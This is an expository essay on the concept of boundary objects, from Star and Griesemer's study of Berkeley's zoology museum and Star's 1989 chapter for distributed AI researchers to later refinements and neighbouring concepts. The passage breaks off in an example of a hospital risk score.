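# Boundary objects between AI systems and human operators

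## The museum study that defined the boundary object

A boundary object is something that several groups use for different purposes without first agreeing on what it means. The term emerged in the late 1980s in science and technology studies, a field that studies science and engineering as work people do in particular organisations, with particular tools and funding.

An alarm in a chemical plant is a simple example. The control system sounds the alarm when the temperature reading in a reactor goes over a set limit. The engineer who maintains the system uses the alarm as a clue to the machine's internal state, the values inside it that, with its inputs, determine what it does next. The reactor may be hot, or a sensor may have drifted. The operator (a person who runs, supervises or acts on the output of a machine while it is in use) has no time to find out which, so they follow the standard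 operating procedure (SOP), the written steps the company requires for this condition, and open the cooling valve. Four months later, an inspector finds the alarm in a log, compares its time with the time the valve opened, and decides whether the plant kept to its licence. All three can use the alarm without agreeing on what it is for, because it has the same name, limit and time stamp for each of them.

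Sociologists would put the engineer, the operator and the inspector in different social worlds. A social world is a group held together by a shared activity and shared commitments, such as nurses, trappers or software engineers, and its members can work for different employers. For information to pass from one social world to another, someone has to restate it in a form that people in the other can use. This work is called translation. In the plant, one person turned a stream of temperature readings into a single named alarm, and another turned the alarm into numbered steps.

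Star and Griesemer (1989) developed the concept of the boundary object in *Institutional Ecology, 'Translations' and Boundary Objects*, a history of the Museum of Vertebrate Zoology at the University of California, Berkeley, from 1907 to 1939. Susan Leigh Star was a sociologist with a post in computer science, and she also presented the concept to artificial intelligence researchers in a separate chapter. James Griesemer was a philosopher of biology. They asked how a science can produce findings that hold across places and decades when the people who supply its material want different things from it. They found that the people involved in the museum's work had not come to agree, and that the work had not suffered as a result. This differs from a common answer, which is that nature eventually forces everyone to agree.

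### What each party wanted

Annie Montague Alexander, heir to a Hawaiian shipping and sugar fortune, founded the museum in 1908 and paid for its building, salaries and expeditions. She saw California's animals disappearing as farms and towns spread, and she wanted a record of them. She also wanted to show the public what conservation and zoological research could do, but was much less interested in evolutionary theory. She approved expenses in minute detail, hired and fired staff, and had to agree to each expedition before it left. She also contributed more than 20,000 of the museum's specimens.

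Joseph Grinnell, whom Alexander chose as the first director, wanted to develop a theory of how changing environments drive natural selection. Darwin had written little about the precise environmental forces behind adaptation. To study them, Grinnell needed animals collected from the same places over tens or hundreds of years, each with a record of where, when and in what surroundings it was caught. These records mattered more to him than the skins. NSC Alliance's *Museum Collections Document a Century of Change* (2016) puts the collection under his directorship at nearly 108,000 specimens and some 20,000 pages of field notes, and reports his belief that its greatest value would come only after many years. He also contributed his own animals, 8,000 birds and 2,000 mammals according to the Online Archive of California's guide to the *Grinnell (Joseph and Hilda W.) Papers, 1886-1967*. He wanted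 to raise the standing of western science too. In a letter of November 1907, he told Alexander that their own people should write up a set of Alaskan mammals, even though the federal Biological Survey would finish sooner, because he meant to build "a center of authority on this coast".

The amateur collectors came from California's nature clubs. They liked the expeditions, kept their own collections, and hoped that taking part in real science would make their conservation campaigns more credible.

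The trappers mostly cared about neither science nor conservation. They traded animals for money or information about hunting, or swapped a rare animal for a dull but edible one. In 1911 Alexander complained about a trapper called Knowles, who had sent two broken skulls. She wrote that it seemed impossible to get a trapper to kill an animal without hitting it on the head, and that the extra care the museum required in skinning annoyed them.

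University administrators, by contrast, wanted Berkeley to compete with the eastern universities, and they judged the museum by its funding and prestige. Alexander took offence when a letter from the university's president described her work in terms of dollars. Grinnell placated her by explaining that money was the common standard and that the administrators did not know any better. Star and Griesemer count even the animals as participants, because collectors had to use bait to get their unwitting cooperation.

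The participants agreed on less than the museum's success would suggest. Many wanted to preserve California's nature, and those who did not could take part for money. Everyone came to accept one practical commitment, that the museum should keep samples of the state's animals as intact and well labelled as possible. The amateurs and trappers could leave the matter there, while Grinnell used the well-labelled skins as a starting point for his argument with other scientists. Cooperation without consensus, in this case, means that people agreed on what to do with a dead animal without agreeing on why anyone should want it.

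The museum's parties had different aims but seldom clashed directly, so the result may not carry over to groups whose interests are opposed. Star and Griesemer acknowledge something close to this in an endnote, where they thank an anonymous referee for pointing out the limits of a cooperation model and the role of conflict and authority in science.

### Plastic, yet robust

Star and Griesemer define boundary objects as "plastic enough to adapt to local needs" of the several parties that use them, and "robust enough to maintain a common identity across sites". The objects are weakly structured while the parties share them, and become strongly structured when a single party uses them at its own site. Some are concrete, like a skull, and others are abstract, like a species.

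A bobcat specimen shows how a boundary object can be weakly structured in common use and strongly structured in each party's own workplace. As the bobcat passes between the parties, only a few things about it have to stay fixed: which animal it is, where it came from, that it is intact, and its label. Each party then adds a great deal for its own purposes. Grinnell links the bobcat to a subspecies, an altitude and a date, and plots it on a map beside the rainfall. A trapper grades the skin and names a price. Alexander sees one more animal preserved. The parties don't have to share these additions with one another, so the additions can't cause disputes. The alarm in the chemical plant is structured the same way, with a few fields that everyone shares and much more that each person who handles it adds for local use.

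A boundary object has to be both plastic and robust. If it were only plastic, nobody could be sure that the bobcat on the map was the bobcat in the drawer, and if it were only robust, each party would have to adopt somebody else's entire way of seeing it. Star and Griesemer do not specify how much of each quality is enough or offer a way to measure it, and instead judge that there was enough of both because the museum kept running.

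### How, and not why

Star and Griesemer credit the museum's success to both methods standardisation and boundary objects. Methods standardisation means getting different groups to do a task the same way without requiring them to agree on why.

Grinnell's course handout on collecting gave students strict rules. They had to number everything from one expedition in a single series, including nests, eggs and road-kills. They had to record the place of capture with its altitude and county, and watch their punctuation. They put cheek-pouch contents and faeces in small labelled envelopes. They had to write full notes even when the information seemed worthless, because nobody could foresee what a later reader would need. A specimen's posture also mattered, because a limb that stiffens in the wrong position makes the animal harder to measure and store.

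This fussiness makes sense given how the material was used. Grinnell and his colleagues turned specimens and notes into a list of the species present at each place. From the lists they drew maps of ecological zones, using certain species as markers. Separately, they drew maps of temperature, humidity and other conditions. They then overlaid the two sets of maps and used the closest matches to rank the conditions that might limit a species' range. A vague label could spoil the final map, and by then nobody would be able to go back and ask the collector.

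None of the collectors had to understand any of that. The rules were "stringent and simple", so an amateur with no training in biology could follow them in a tent. Grinnell kept disputes over evolution out of the field by specifying how to do the work but not what it was about or why it mattered. He also had to keep the directions from becoming too elaborate, because that would have spoiled the camping trips, and collectors who did not enjoy the trips would have stayed at home. Star and Griesemer compare the rules to a mesh that a collector's work had to pass through to earn money or recognition, with holes wide enough for most of it. Alexander cared about curation and hardly at all about the theories, so once she and Grinnell had committed to the methods, he could theorise as he liked.

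Star and Griesemer call methods control necessary for ecological work on this scale, but they say only briefly that holding such different worlds together took other means too. The case shows why. Standard methods make one collector's information compatible with another's, but they do not give a university president a reason to house the museum or a trapper a reason to sell to it. Each party needed something in the shared work that it could use for its own ends. California and the collection met that need in a way that a rule about labels could not.

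Star and Griesemer also hold that nobody engineered the boundary objects as such. The objects emerged as the groups worked together, whereas Grinnell wrote and enforced the methods. Star and Griesemer's own narrative doesn't quite fit this claim, because they credit Grinnell and Alexander with a brilliant opening move in drawing a line around the state and making everything inside it the museum's concern. Perhaps the fairest reading is that Grinnell and Alexander chose the line but could not control how everyone else would interpret it.

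### Four types

Star and Griesemer list some of the ways groups with conflicting views can manage the conflict. The groups can settle for a lowest common denominator, share an object that each can reshape, draw on a common store, each ignore whatever it does not need, work in parallel with limited standard exchanges, or divide the work into stages. The museum used a mixture of these, from which Star and Griesemer identify four types of boundary object. They warn that the list of types is not exhaustive and that real cases combine them. Star grew less interested in sorting things into kinds. In the preface to *Grenzobjekte und Medienforschung* (2017), a German collection of her papers, her colleague and partner Geoffrey Bowker recalls her view that the real question is when something is a boundary object.

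A **repository** is an ordered pile of things with a standard index, such as a library or the museum's own collection. It helps when groups work with different units. One visitor may want a single bird and another every bird from one valley, and both can use the index to find what they need in the same cabinets without discussing their purposes. Grinnell held that any specimen or record out of order was lost, and had perhaps better not exist, since it took up space.

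An **ideal type** is a description that fits no single case exactly, such as a diagram or an atlas. Star and Griesemer describe ideal types as a road map that is good enough for everybody. The museum's example is the species. A species description leaves out whatever is peculiar to one animal or place, so no animal matches it in every detail. Because the description is vague, an amateur can use the species name to identify a bird in a tree, and a theorist can use the same name to argue about descent. Ideal types suit groups that work at different levels of abstraction.

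With **coincident boundaries**, groups share an outline and fill it differently, as the museum's collaborators did with maps of California. Amateur collectors and conservationists drew maps that looked like ordinary road maps, with campsites, trails and places to collect. The professional biologists drew the same state borders but filled them with shaded "life zones", an abstract ecological category. Both groups knew they were dealing with the same territory, so each could work alone and the results would still concern the same place. The state outline also gave Grinnell a natural laboratory of manageable size and let the university claim to be serving the people of California.

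A **standardised form** collects the same information from everyone who fills it in. The museum gave amateur collectors one to complete whenever they caught an animal. The sociologist Bruno Latour calls the result an "immutable mobile", something that can travel a long way without its information changing. The alarm log in the chemical plant comes closest to this type.

Methods standardisation is an activity and the standardised form is an object, though both seem to amount to people recording things in the same way. The method is the agreed way of catching, preparing and describing an animal. The form is the sheet of paper that then passes from the collector to the curator, each of whom has a use for it.

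Star and Griesemer say that forms are useful partly because they delete local uncertainties, which does help a curator with thousands of sheets. But if a collector is unsure which side of a ridge an animal came from, a form with no place for that doubt omits it. Grinnell's rule to write full notes, however worthless they seemed, could preserve such details, and the museum kept the notebooks as well as the forms.

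### One passage point or several

By 1989, Latour, Michel Callon and John Law were already using the word "translation" to describe how scientists gain authority by enlisting others. The best-known case, in *Some elements of a sociology of translation* (Callon, 1986), is about three marine biologists who came back from Japan with a technique for raising scallops. They wanted to try it in St Brieuc Bay in Brittany, where the stock was shrinking. In Japan, growers gave the larvae a surface to anchor on, sheltered from predators. Nobody knew whether the French species would anchor in the same way.

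The three biologists made that question matter to everyone involved. The fishermen wanted a long-term income, other scientists wanted to know more about scallops, and the scallops, on the biologists' account, wanted to survive. Each group could reach its goal only through the biologists' research, which made the research what Callon calls an obligatory passage point. In the next step, which he calls interessement, the biologists put devices between their allies and anyone who might draw those allies away. These devices included a line of netted bags that kept starfish away from the larvae and a series of meetings where the fishermen's representatives saw graphs of the declining catch. The attempt eventually failed, and Callon concludes that translation never reaches a final, secure state.

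Star and Griesemer adopted much of this model but objected to its shape. They compare it to a funnel, in which many people's concerns pass through one party's narrow opening. The story then has to be told from the viewpoint of that party, usually a scientist or a manager. At Berkeley, several people were trying to channel one another's concerns through their own work at the same time. Collectors who wanted scientific recognition had to use Grinnell's methods. Grinnell depended on Alexander for money and permission to travel, and Alexander needed the university to house her museum. Each had to make their own work central without driving the others away, and unless they were willing to use force, that meant leaving the others' interests intact. Star and Griesemer call their alternative ecological, following the sociologist Everett Hughes, because they study the whole enterprise and give no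 party's viewpoint priority.

The contrast is real, but it partly reflects how the story is told. Callon chose to follow the three biologists, and he knew that other groups were also trying to win over their allies. In his account, however, the biologists have to weaken or cut those rival ties. At the museum, boundary objects allowed the rival ties to stay in place, so a trapper who sold skins to the museum went on working as a trapper.

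The parties were not necessarily equals. *Boundary Objects*, a short online guide to the concept, notes that Star and Griesemer contrast boundary objects with coercion, silencing and the imposition of one group's representations, and infers that boundary objects are the more egalitarian way for groups to deal with one another. That goes somewhat further than the museum case does. Star and Griesemer do claim that protocols which merely impose one group's vision on the others are sure to fail, but Grinnell still set the museum's protocols and the collectors had to follow them.

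### Whose letters survived

Star and Griesemer criticise accounts told from the manager's point of view, but admit that their own "still contains a managerial bias". They describe Grinnell, the director, and Alexander, the patron, in far more detail than the amateur collectors or anyone else. They attribute this to the archives, since the university kept the papers of the people who ran the museum in one place, while the traces of the collectors are scattered. Many of the letters Star and Griesemer quote are between Grinnell and Alexander. Grinnell may even have designed the system used to file the museum's correspondence from 1908 to 1930, according to the Online Archive of California.

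Star and Griesemer warn that historians can mistake their own starting point for the structure of the network. Their remedy is to start again from people who look peripheral, such as taxidermists and commercial specimen dealers, but their 1989 study does not do this. This gap matters for the theory as well as the history, because the claim that a boundary object serves every party needs evidence from every party. The evidence is good for Grinnell and Alexander and thinner for the amateurs, though a collector's field notebook from 1911 survives. Knowles the trapper appears only in Alexander's letter about the broken skulls, so his side of the bargain is known only from his customer's account.

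## The concept's beginnings in artificial intelligence research

Star first set out the concept of boundary objects for computer scientists, although the museum became its best-known example. She submitted *The Structure of Ill-Structured Solutions* to a symposium on distributed artificial intelligence at Lake Arrowhead, California, in May 1988, and it came out as a book chapter the following year. Sebastian Gießmann, a media scholar who wrote a commentary on the chapter for the German collection of Star's papers, identifies it as the text that introduced boundary objects. He also notes that the chapter's bibliography lists the museum study under an earlier title, "Institutional Ecology, 'Translations', and Coherence". The words "boundary objects" apparently replaced "coherence" later.

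In the mid-1980s, Star did fieldwork among artificial intelligence (AI) researchers, mostly at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), and she worked for years with Carl Hewitt of its AI laboratory. They studied how human communities dealt with problems that had come up in AI. Gießmann reports that Star wrote an article criticising AI's visions and its use of people as research material, but withdrew it after a journal had accepted it because she realised it would ridicule the people she had been observing.

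### Many problem-solvers and no centre

Distributed AI is the study of how many separate programs or machines can solve a problem together without a central controller or a common set of beliefs. In a typical case, a network of sensors, each sensor covers only its own area and its readings contain errors, so no single sensor can work out what is happening. The sensors have to exchange and revise tentative interpretations to reach a result that makes sense for the whole network, even though every calculation is local.

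Distributed AI was a young field when *Report on the Workshop on Distributed AI* (Davis, 1980) described a first meeting of 22 people, who held a wide range of views on what the topic was. Three years later, Stephanie Cammarata, David McArthur and Randall Steeb concluded in a report for the RAND Corporation, quoted by Gießmann, that there were "no general algorithms to dictate optimum cooperation".

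Much of this research took teamwork as its model. Star describes Randall Davis, the MIT researcher who compiled the workshop report, as treating cooperation as a kind of compromise between potentially conflicting views. The parties cooperate because none can solve the problem alone, or because pooling their efforts makes their work more compatible. Star thought this left out the hard case, in which two parties have incompatible ways of deciding what is true. The AI literature generally assumed that cooperation requires mutual understanding, and she asked what sort of understanding could support it in that case.

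### Open systems and due process

Hewitt had already argued that every non-trivial real-world system is an open system, which gives a reason to expect this hard case everywhere. In an open system, new information reaches the parts at different times, the parts have no access to one another's internal workings, and the whole keeps changing. No central authority can settle disagreements, and nobody can permanently decide what the system has to take into account.

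Suppose an office's accounts department has records showing that a customer has paid, while the sales department's records show that she has not. One set may be out of date, or the two departments may count different things as payment. Requiring both to keep identical records would remove the contradiction, but it might also remove information one of them needs. Star, following Hewitt, holds that strict rules set in advance reduce the range of problems an open system can solve.

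Hewitt called the alternative "due process", borrowing the legal term for fair procedures for hearing evidence. In an organisation, it means the work people and computers do, with the time and money they have, to produce information sound enough to act on. Hewitt described it as "an arena in which beliefs and proposals can be gathered, analyzed, and debated", and he wanted it to leave a record of how a decision came about. It is difficult to know when to stop, because someone has to decide that the evidence is sufficient and reliable, and the parties may have no common standard for either.

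Elihu Gerson, a sociologist, and Star studied this difficulty in a group that set rates at a health insurer. Their article, *Analyzing Due Process in the Workplace* (1986), appeared in the same journal issue as Hewitt's on offices as open systems. The insurer's staff had to reconcile conflicting evidence and commitments without a standard that anyone could enforce. Gerson and Star found no formal solution, because no written description of the work could anticipate everything that might come up, and later events could always contradict it. The staff instead made local, temporary compromises that were good enough for the work to go on. The conclusion that a formal solution is impossible everywhere depends on Hewitt's general claim about open systems, which this one office illustrates but cannot prove.

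### From Turing to Durkheim

Star begins the 1989 chapter by asking how anyone would know that a distributed system was intelligent. The usual answer came from the mathematician Alan Turing, who in 1950 proposed a test based on a party game. A questioner exchanges written messages with a man and a woman and tries to work out which is which. Turing replaced the man with a computer that imitates a woman, and asked whether the questioner could still tell.

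Star objects that the Turing test assumes a closed world, in which one person judges and there is no doubt about what counts as a correct performance, in this case stereotyped female behaviour. Turing thought a digital computer could handle any new situation if it had enough storage and speed. Star replies that no amount of storage can deal with conflicting viewpoints inside a system, because its parts interpret the information differently.

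Star proposed replacing the Turing test with a "Durkheim test". Émile Durkheim was a French sociologist who argued that some facts about a society do not reduce to facts about its members. For example, calling each suicide pathological does not explain why suicide rates differ from place to place. Star wanted to judge computer systems at the level of the community as well. The test would follow a community's "design, acceptance, use and modification of a system" as they happened. A system would count as intelligent to the extent that it was useful in the community's work, could adapt, and could accommodate several points of view while improving communication across them.

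A chemical plant's alarm system could sound at exactly the right temperature and still do badly on this test if the operators have learned to silence it because it goes off too often, or if the inspector cannot make sense of its log. Such faults come from the relation between the machine and the people around it, so inspecting the machine alone would miss them. For the same reason, Star says the community has to take part while the system is being designed, and that the test should not wait until the design is finished.

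The Durkheim test is more a proposal about where to look than a procedure. Gießmann points out that Star hardly develops its criteria and returns to it only at the end of the chapter. The test is also difficult to carry out, because Star says that testing one part of an open system gives unreliable results and that testing the whole is never possible, but she does not explain how to choose something in between. Nor does she say what to conclude when a system helps one group and burdens another. Whether the system is "useful to the community" then depends on who is judging, which is the sort of dispute that due process was supposed to settle.

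### The frame problem as a disagreement

Star then connects due process to the frame problem, which AI researchers encountered when they tried to give machines logical descriptions of a changing world. Each time something happens, the machine must work out which parts of its description are still true. If a robot pushes a chair across a room, the chair's position changes but the colour of the walls does not, and the robot cannot stop to check its whole description.

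Star argues that researchers had wrongly treated this as a problem for a single actor. A robot moving through a new place encounters other actors and events, which may bring information that does not fit its assumptions. It has to decide which evidence matters, what it can take for granted and what to discard. An organisation has to decide the same things when two departments disagree. The robot's conflict is between old and new experience and the organisation's is between parties, but Star considers the structure identical. She adds that people routinely solve both problems, which is why she studies how they do it.

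The comparison works better for some versions of the frame problem than for others. Star's argument applies more directly to deciding what is relevant in a busy setting, where other people cause most of the changes. It does not give a programmer a way to represent the fact that pushing a chair does not repaint the walls, which a robot has to know even when it is alone in a room and nobody else's viewpoint is involved.

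### Scientists as a model for machines

William Kornfeld and Hewitt had suggested in 1981 that scientific communities could serve as a model for distributed computing. Scientists have no central source that sends results to everyone. News of a result may take days or years to reach another laboratory, if it arrives at all, and the people there may have different aims and methods. Even so, scientists produce findings that hold up in many places. Star borrows the ecologist Richard Levins's idea that truth is found where independent lies intersect. Each scientist has a partial view shaped by local habits and resources, and in her account robust findings come from combining those views.

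She drew on two historical cases, the Berkeley museum and a group of English researchers who studied the brain and nervous system in the late nineteenth century. Some of these researchers treated patients and others did basic research. The clinicians thought in terms of individual cases and wanted a cure soon, while the basic researchers wanted generalisations and could wait longer for them. The two groups also treated interruptions differently. Clinicians dealt with side effects on the spot and left them out of the published case, whereas basic researchers had to control or explain anomalies.

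Shared objects helped these researchers work together despite the distance between them. Early atlases of the brain matched no real brain exactly, but both sides could use them to communicate. Hospitals also gave night attendants forms for recording patients' epileptic seizures and symptoms. Clinical researchers later added the entries to a larger body of data, which they used to build theories of how the brain works. An attendant could fill in the form without knowing the theories, much as an amateur collector could label a bird for Grinnell.

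Star presents boundary objects as a data structure suited to distributed AI. She compares them with a blackboard, a program design in which several specialised programs work on a problem by reading and adding to a common store of partial results. Like a blackboard, a boundary object is shared by a group whose members see things differently. But she thinks one blackboard is not enough, because groups can differ in several ways, and each of the four types of boundary object from the museum study suits a different one. The result is a system of blackboards that includes people as well as machines.

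Star chose her title as a reply to Herbert Simon's 1973 paper *The Structure of Ill Structured Problems*. Simon, one of the founders of AI, held that no definite line separates well-structured from ill-structured problems, and saw no reason to think that AI needed new concepts to handle the latter. Star offered a new concept and shifted attention from the problems to the solutions. She argued that the solutions communities actually use are often inconsistent, ambiguous and illogical, but still work. On this view, it would be a mistake to search for one logical language that every part of a system could use.

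The term "data structure" overstates what Star delivered. A programmer would expect a specification of what the structure contains and which operations a machine can perform on it. Star gives conditions, examples, advantages and a diagram for each type, but no algorithm or working program. She describes the concept as a metaphor, a model and a high-level requirement. The requirement, that an object keep its identity while each user adapts it, is clear enough, but she doesn't explain how a machine could tell whether a change had damaged that identity.

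### Was the concept made for AI?

The history supports a limited version of this claim. Star introduced boundary objects to an AI audience as an answer to a problem AI researchers recognised, and she expected the concept to help them design systems. Hewitt's work on open systems gave her a reason to look for forms of cooperation that did not depend on agreement. The earlier title of the museum study suggests that the concept became central to that paper late in its writing, although a title alone cannot show what the draft contained.

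Gießmann observes, however, that Star built the concept on museums, libraries, maps and forms, and used no examples from computing. Star's work on the brain researchers dates back to her 1983 doctoral dissertation in sociology. In the chapter, she traces the question of how groups with different definitions of a situation interact to early sociologists such as Robert Park and Georg Simmel. She also used the museum in both texts, so their order of publication is weak evidence of which line of work came first in her thinking. It is fair to say that she formulated the concept for AI researchers using what she knew about scientists, rather than taking an AI technique and later applying it to people.

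### The move into other fields

Readers outside AI mostly learned of the concept through the museum study. Gießmann attributes the chapter's smaller readership to its unusual place of publication. The museum study does not discuss robots or blackboards, though Star and Griesemer end it by suggesting the design of complex computer systems as a subject for further work.

Researchers took up some of the chapter's concerns in computer-supported cooperative work, the study of how groups use computers to work together, and in information systems, the study of computing in organisations. They already studied people with different jobs and priorities, so they did not need persuading that a system's users might disagree. Star published in both fields. In 1996, the journal *Information Systems Research* published her study with Karen Ruhleder of a large system meant to help biologists who worked on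 a species of worm share information. They argued that people learn to use such infrastructure as members of a particular community, and that they notice it mainly when it breaks down. This is close in spirit to the Durkheim test, because the quality of the software does not by itself determine whether a community can use it.

Star also revised her view of what keeps a shared record stable. In 1989 she had used Latour's term "immutable mobiles" for what forms produce, as if information stayed the same on its own once written down. In a 1995 essay on formal representations, which Gießmann regards as the chapter's real sequel, she described such records as travelling along a "re-representation path". At each stop, people have to decide what may change and what must stay fixed, and do further work to keep the record usable. In 1999 she and the sociologist Anselm Strauss returned to this kind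 of labour in an article on visible and invisible work for the journal *Computer Supported Cooperative Work*, by which time she was studying the people who maintained the shared object as much as the object itself.

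## What counts as a boundary object and what does not

As the concept spread, people found boundary objects almost everywhere, and audiences kept asking Star what was *not* one. They asked about single words, national flags, the Bible and the Beatles. She had always avoided ruling on how others used the term, because she thought it unseemly and against the spirit of the concept. She eventually answered them together in *Ceci n'est pas un objet-frontière !* ("This is not a boundary object!") (Star, 2010), where she restated the concept as three components and complained that most people had kept only one.

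### Three components

The component everyone kept is interpretive flexibility, the capacity of one object to mean different things to different groups, as the maps of California did at the museum. Star admits that philosophers and historians will find this unsurprising, and that it is true of any object. Interpretive flexibility alone therefore can't distinguish boundary objects from other objects.

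Star also required the object's structure to fit each group's information and work needs. In 1989 she and Griesemer had written only of information needs, but by 2010 she wanted to add work, in a sense broad enough to include skiing or hiking together. She argues that these needs limit the forms that cooperation without consensus can take. People who need to gather things one at a time and keep the peculiarities of each will end up with something like a repository, where items that don't agree can sit side by side. A collection of medical case studies is one example.

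The remaining component is that groups move back and forth between the loose version of an object they share and the tighter versions they make for their own use. Star's best illustration comes from David Ferrier, a nineteenth-century physiologist whose brain research she had studied. Ferrier had mapped the functions of a monkey's brain to the millimetre by applying electric current to its surface. He wanted to write about the human brain but had no human subjects, so he copied the circles from his monkey map onto a drawing of a human brain. Star compares this to explaining the traffic in Cleveland with a map of the Paris Métro. The paper was still a great success, and she wondered why.

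She answers that the map could be useful without being accurate. Like the brain atlases, it let clinicians and basic researchers talk to one another and exchange data. A clinician who needed a proper map for an operation would first adapt Ferrier's drawing, as would a physiologist studying lesions. This step mattered because a surgeon who skipped it would have operated on a patient using a map of a monkey's brain.

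Star complains that much of the research using her concept concentrated on interpretive flexibility, and often confused it with the movement back and forth between an object's vague common form and its precise private one. The American flag, for example, has interpretive flexibility because Americans interpret it in many ways, but nobody has to turn a vague common flag into a precise private one to get a job done. Star thought it would be more interesting to study how the people who make, advertise and sell American flags arrange their work with one another than to repeat that the flag means different things to different people.

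The habit continued after her article. More than ten years later, Cizeron and colleagues (2021), in *Objet-frontière*, still urged researchers to keep interpretive flexibility and infrastructure closely connected, as they were in the original concept.

### Limits of scale and time

Star had already set some limits in October 1997, in a message headed "boundary objects" to an academic mailing list. She agreed with someone there who had complained of "theoretical bloating". She found the concept most useful "at a middle level of scale", for explaining arrangements that communities keep up over a reasonably long time. She saw little use in applying it to a passing event or a sentence spoken once, or to something as large as the Holocaust or world peace.

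Star wrote that each of these things has some features of a boundary object, but that the label may cause more confusion than it is worth. Her limits are therefore about where the concept helps someone understand a situation, and they allow exceptions. In 2010 she wrote that the concept helps most at the level of organisations, but accepted that even a single word could qualify. A few words on the Rosetta Stone, or perhaps one, might have been a boundary object between archaeologists and classicists, because the two groups worked on the stone together. A word in ordinary conversation is also open to interpretation, but philosophers of language have better tools for analysing it.

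Bowker recalls that the real question for Star was *when* something is a boundary object. A car can be one, but only while different groups use it in the way her three components describe. A theory can be one too, because Star meant "object" partly as programmers mean it, as something that people or other programs act towards and with. The main weakness of these limits is that she never says how long "reasonably long" is, or where the middle of the scale begins.

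### A short test

Star did not write a checklist, but her components and limits convert into one fairly easily:

- Do two or more groups with different work use the same thing, and can each of them recognise it as the same thing?
- Would they give different accounts of what it is for?
- Does each group get something from it that its own work requires?
- Do people rework a loose shared version into a tighter one for their own use, and return to the shared version when they deal with the others?
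- Has this lasted long enough, and is it small enough in scale, for someone to name the groups and describe their arrangement?

If the answer to every question is yes, the thing is a boundary object for those groups during that period. Adding a group means asking the questions again. *The Boundaries of Boundary Objects (cont'd.)*, a page of an online guide, points out that an object that connects two communities may do nothing for a third, and can stop working for the original two when their needs change.

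Judgments about what counts as a boundary object should come from watching people work. Star learned this in the early 1990s while studying the worm biologists' shared system. Laboratory staff would tell her by telephone that they used the system and liked it. When she visited to watch, they would search for it on their machines, or remember that a colleague who was away that day had it. Several times they said that they used it, but also that they were just about to start. Star was sure these people were honest. They liked the screens when they tried them but could not make the system part of their daily work, and the developers answered their questions in terms they didn't understand.

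The checklist leaves out power. Bowker and Star restricted the concept to relatively equal groups and, according to the same guide, would not count the weights and measures that colonial governments imposed. The guide also cites Isto Huvila, who studied how archaeologists produce their reports and concluded in 2011 that anyone who creates or reshapes a boundary object is trying to gain dominance. If Huvila is right, every boundary object is partly imposed, and equality between groups is a matter of degree. A reader can account for this by asking what would happen to a group that stopped using the object. A trapper could sell his skins elsewhere, but a merchant under a colonial government had little choice about which weights to use.

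### Four neighbouring concepts

An immutable mobile, Latour's term for a record that travels without changing, is useful because its information stays the same everywhere, while a boundary object is useful because each group can rework it. The seizure forms that brain researchers gave to patients' families, as well as to hospital attendants, show the difference. The families ticked symptoms and wrote down the times of seizures, and the researchers could carry those entries into their files and compare them. Star found that the families also wrote notes in the margins. One patient had eaten too much hot soup the day before, another had been out in the night air, and another had travelled alone in a carriage. The doctors treated these notes as unimportant, and they were lost in the files. The ticks and times were immutable mobiles. It is harder to say whether the whole form was a boundary object,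 because the doctors clearly got what they needed from it but the families may not have.

The concept of a **standardised package** comes from *The Molecular Biological Bandwagon in Cancer Research* (Fujimura, 1988), a study of how cancer research changed in the United States. Molecular biologists offered other researchers a theory together with techniques for testing it. The theory was that cancer begins when certain normal genes turn into cancer genes, called oncogenes. The techniques were methods of recombining DNA. Researchers who took up the package got projects that were likely to produce results before the funding ran out. The National Institutes of Health funded 54 oncogene projects in 1983, at a cost of $5.5 million, and 648 in 1987, at $103.2 million.

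Fujimura observes that tailoring the approach to each group would have been very expensive, and she describes the result as "one-size-fits-all". The laboratories that adopted it had to learn new skills, buy new instruments and accept that cancer was a disease of the DNA. By contrast, a trapper who sold a skin to the Berkeley museum had to change very little. A package therefore brings groups to a common approach, which a boundary object does not require. A package can also take over a field more completely, although clinical and epidemiological research that did not use the new methods continued.

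**Boundary negotiating artefacts** are documents and drawings that groups use to work out or shift the boundary between them before a stable shared object exists. For *Boundary Negotiating Artifacts*, Lee (2007) spent more than 200 hours with a team designing a travelling exhibition about wild and domestic dogs for a natural history museum. The team's educators, exhibit designers, fabricators and outside scientists, who acted as curators, had no settled way of working together.

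Lee sorted what they produced into five types. Self-explanation artefacts were private notes, such as the journals one designer had kept for over twenty years. Inclusion artefacts put a new idea before the group. The same designer sketched a small theatre that would present dogs in myth and legend. The educators, already behind schedule, discouraged him from showing the sketch to the curators, who wanted more about culture. He showed it at the next meeting anyway, and the curators got the theatre into the exhibition. Compilation artefacts gathered information for one group to hand to another. Structuring artefacts set out how the exhibition should be organised, and different groups' versions competed. The curators thought their long narrative was the plan, but the educators treated it as raw material and replaced it with their own. Borrowed artefacts were those that people took from other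 groups without telling them. A fabricator who couldn't get a clear answer about what to build cut up the others' plans and sketches and glued together a sheet for each exhibit.

One of the compilation artefacts came close to being a boundary object. Angela, an exhibit designer, made a table showing the graphic artists which images went with which labels. Lee does not count it as a boundary object because Angela invented the column headings as she went along and then had to explain them to the artists. This seems too strict if it means that a boundary object never needs explaining, since Grinnell's collectors needed a handout and a course before they could label specimens. Perhaps a better reason is that nobody routinely relied on the table yet. Lee says that an artefact's status can change with its use, and that boundary negotiating artefacts may be predecessors of boundary objects. If the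 artists had kept using Angela's headings for the next three exhibitions, there would be a good case for calling the table a boundary object.

Lee also makes the broader criticism that boundary objects depend on existing standards, which she thinks makes them more typical of routine projects than of new and complicated ones. The museum study partly supports her, since Grinnell's rules made the specimens usable by others.

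Bowker and Star used the term **boundary infrastructure** for the system that forms when many boundary objects join together. One example they studied is the International Classification of Diseases. A doctor completing a death certificate, a statistician comparing countries and a hospital clerk preparing a bill can all depend on its codes, though they may never deal with one another. Star and Ruhleder noted that nobody can change infrastructure all at once from above, because each part has to keep fitting the others. The whole classification is too large for the short test, but someone could apply the test to a single form or list of codes within it.

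### What kind of boundary is it?

While these concepts distinguish between kinds of object, Paul Carlile, who studied product development, distinguished between kinds of boundary. *Transferring, Translating, and Transforming* (2004) describes three, each more complex than the one before, and pairs each with a process for getting knowledge across it. A hospital program that scores how likely patients are to deteriorate can illustrate all three.

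At a *syntactic* boundary, the groups only lack a common format, and they can transfer information once they have one. If the program sends scores from 0 to 100 and the ward's record system takes numbers from 0 to 1, agreeing on a scale solves the problem. An object at this boundary only needs to have the same fields and units for everybody.

At a *semantic* boundary, the groups share the format but interpret it differently. The developers may intend a score of 0.8 to rank a patient against others, while a nurse reads it as an 80 per cent chance of deterioration. Carlile calls the process for handling this translation, using the word more narrowly than Callon and Star did. An object has to help each side find out what the other means, for instance by showing some past patients alongside their scores.

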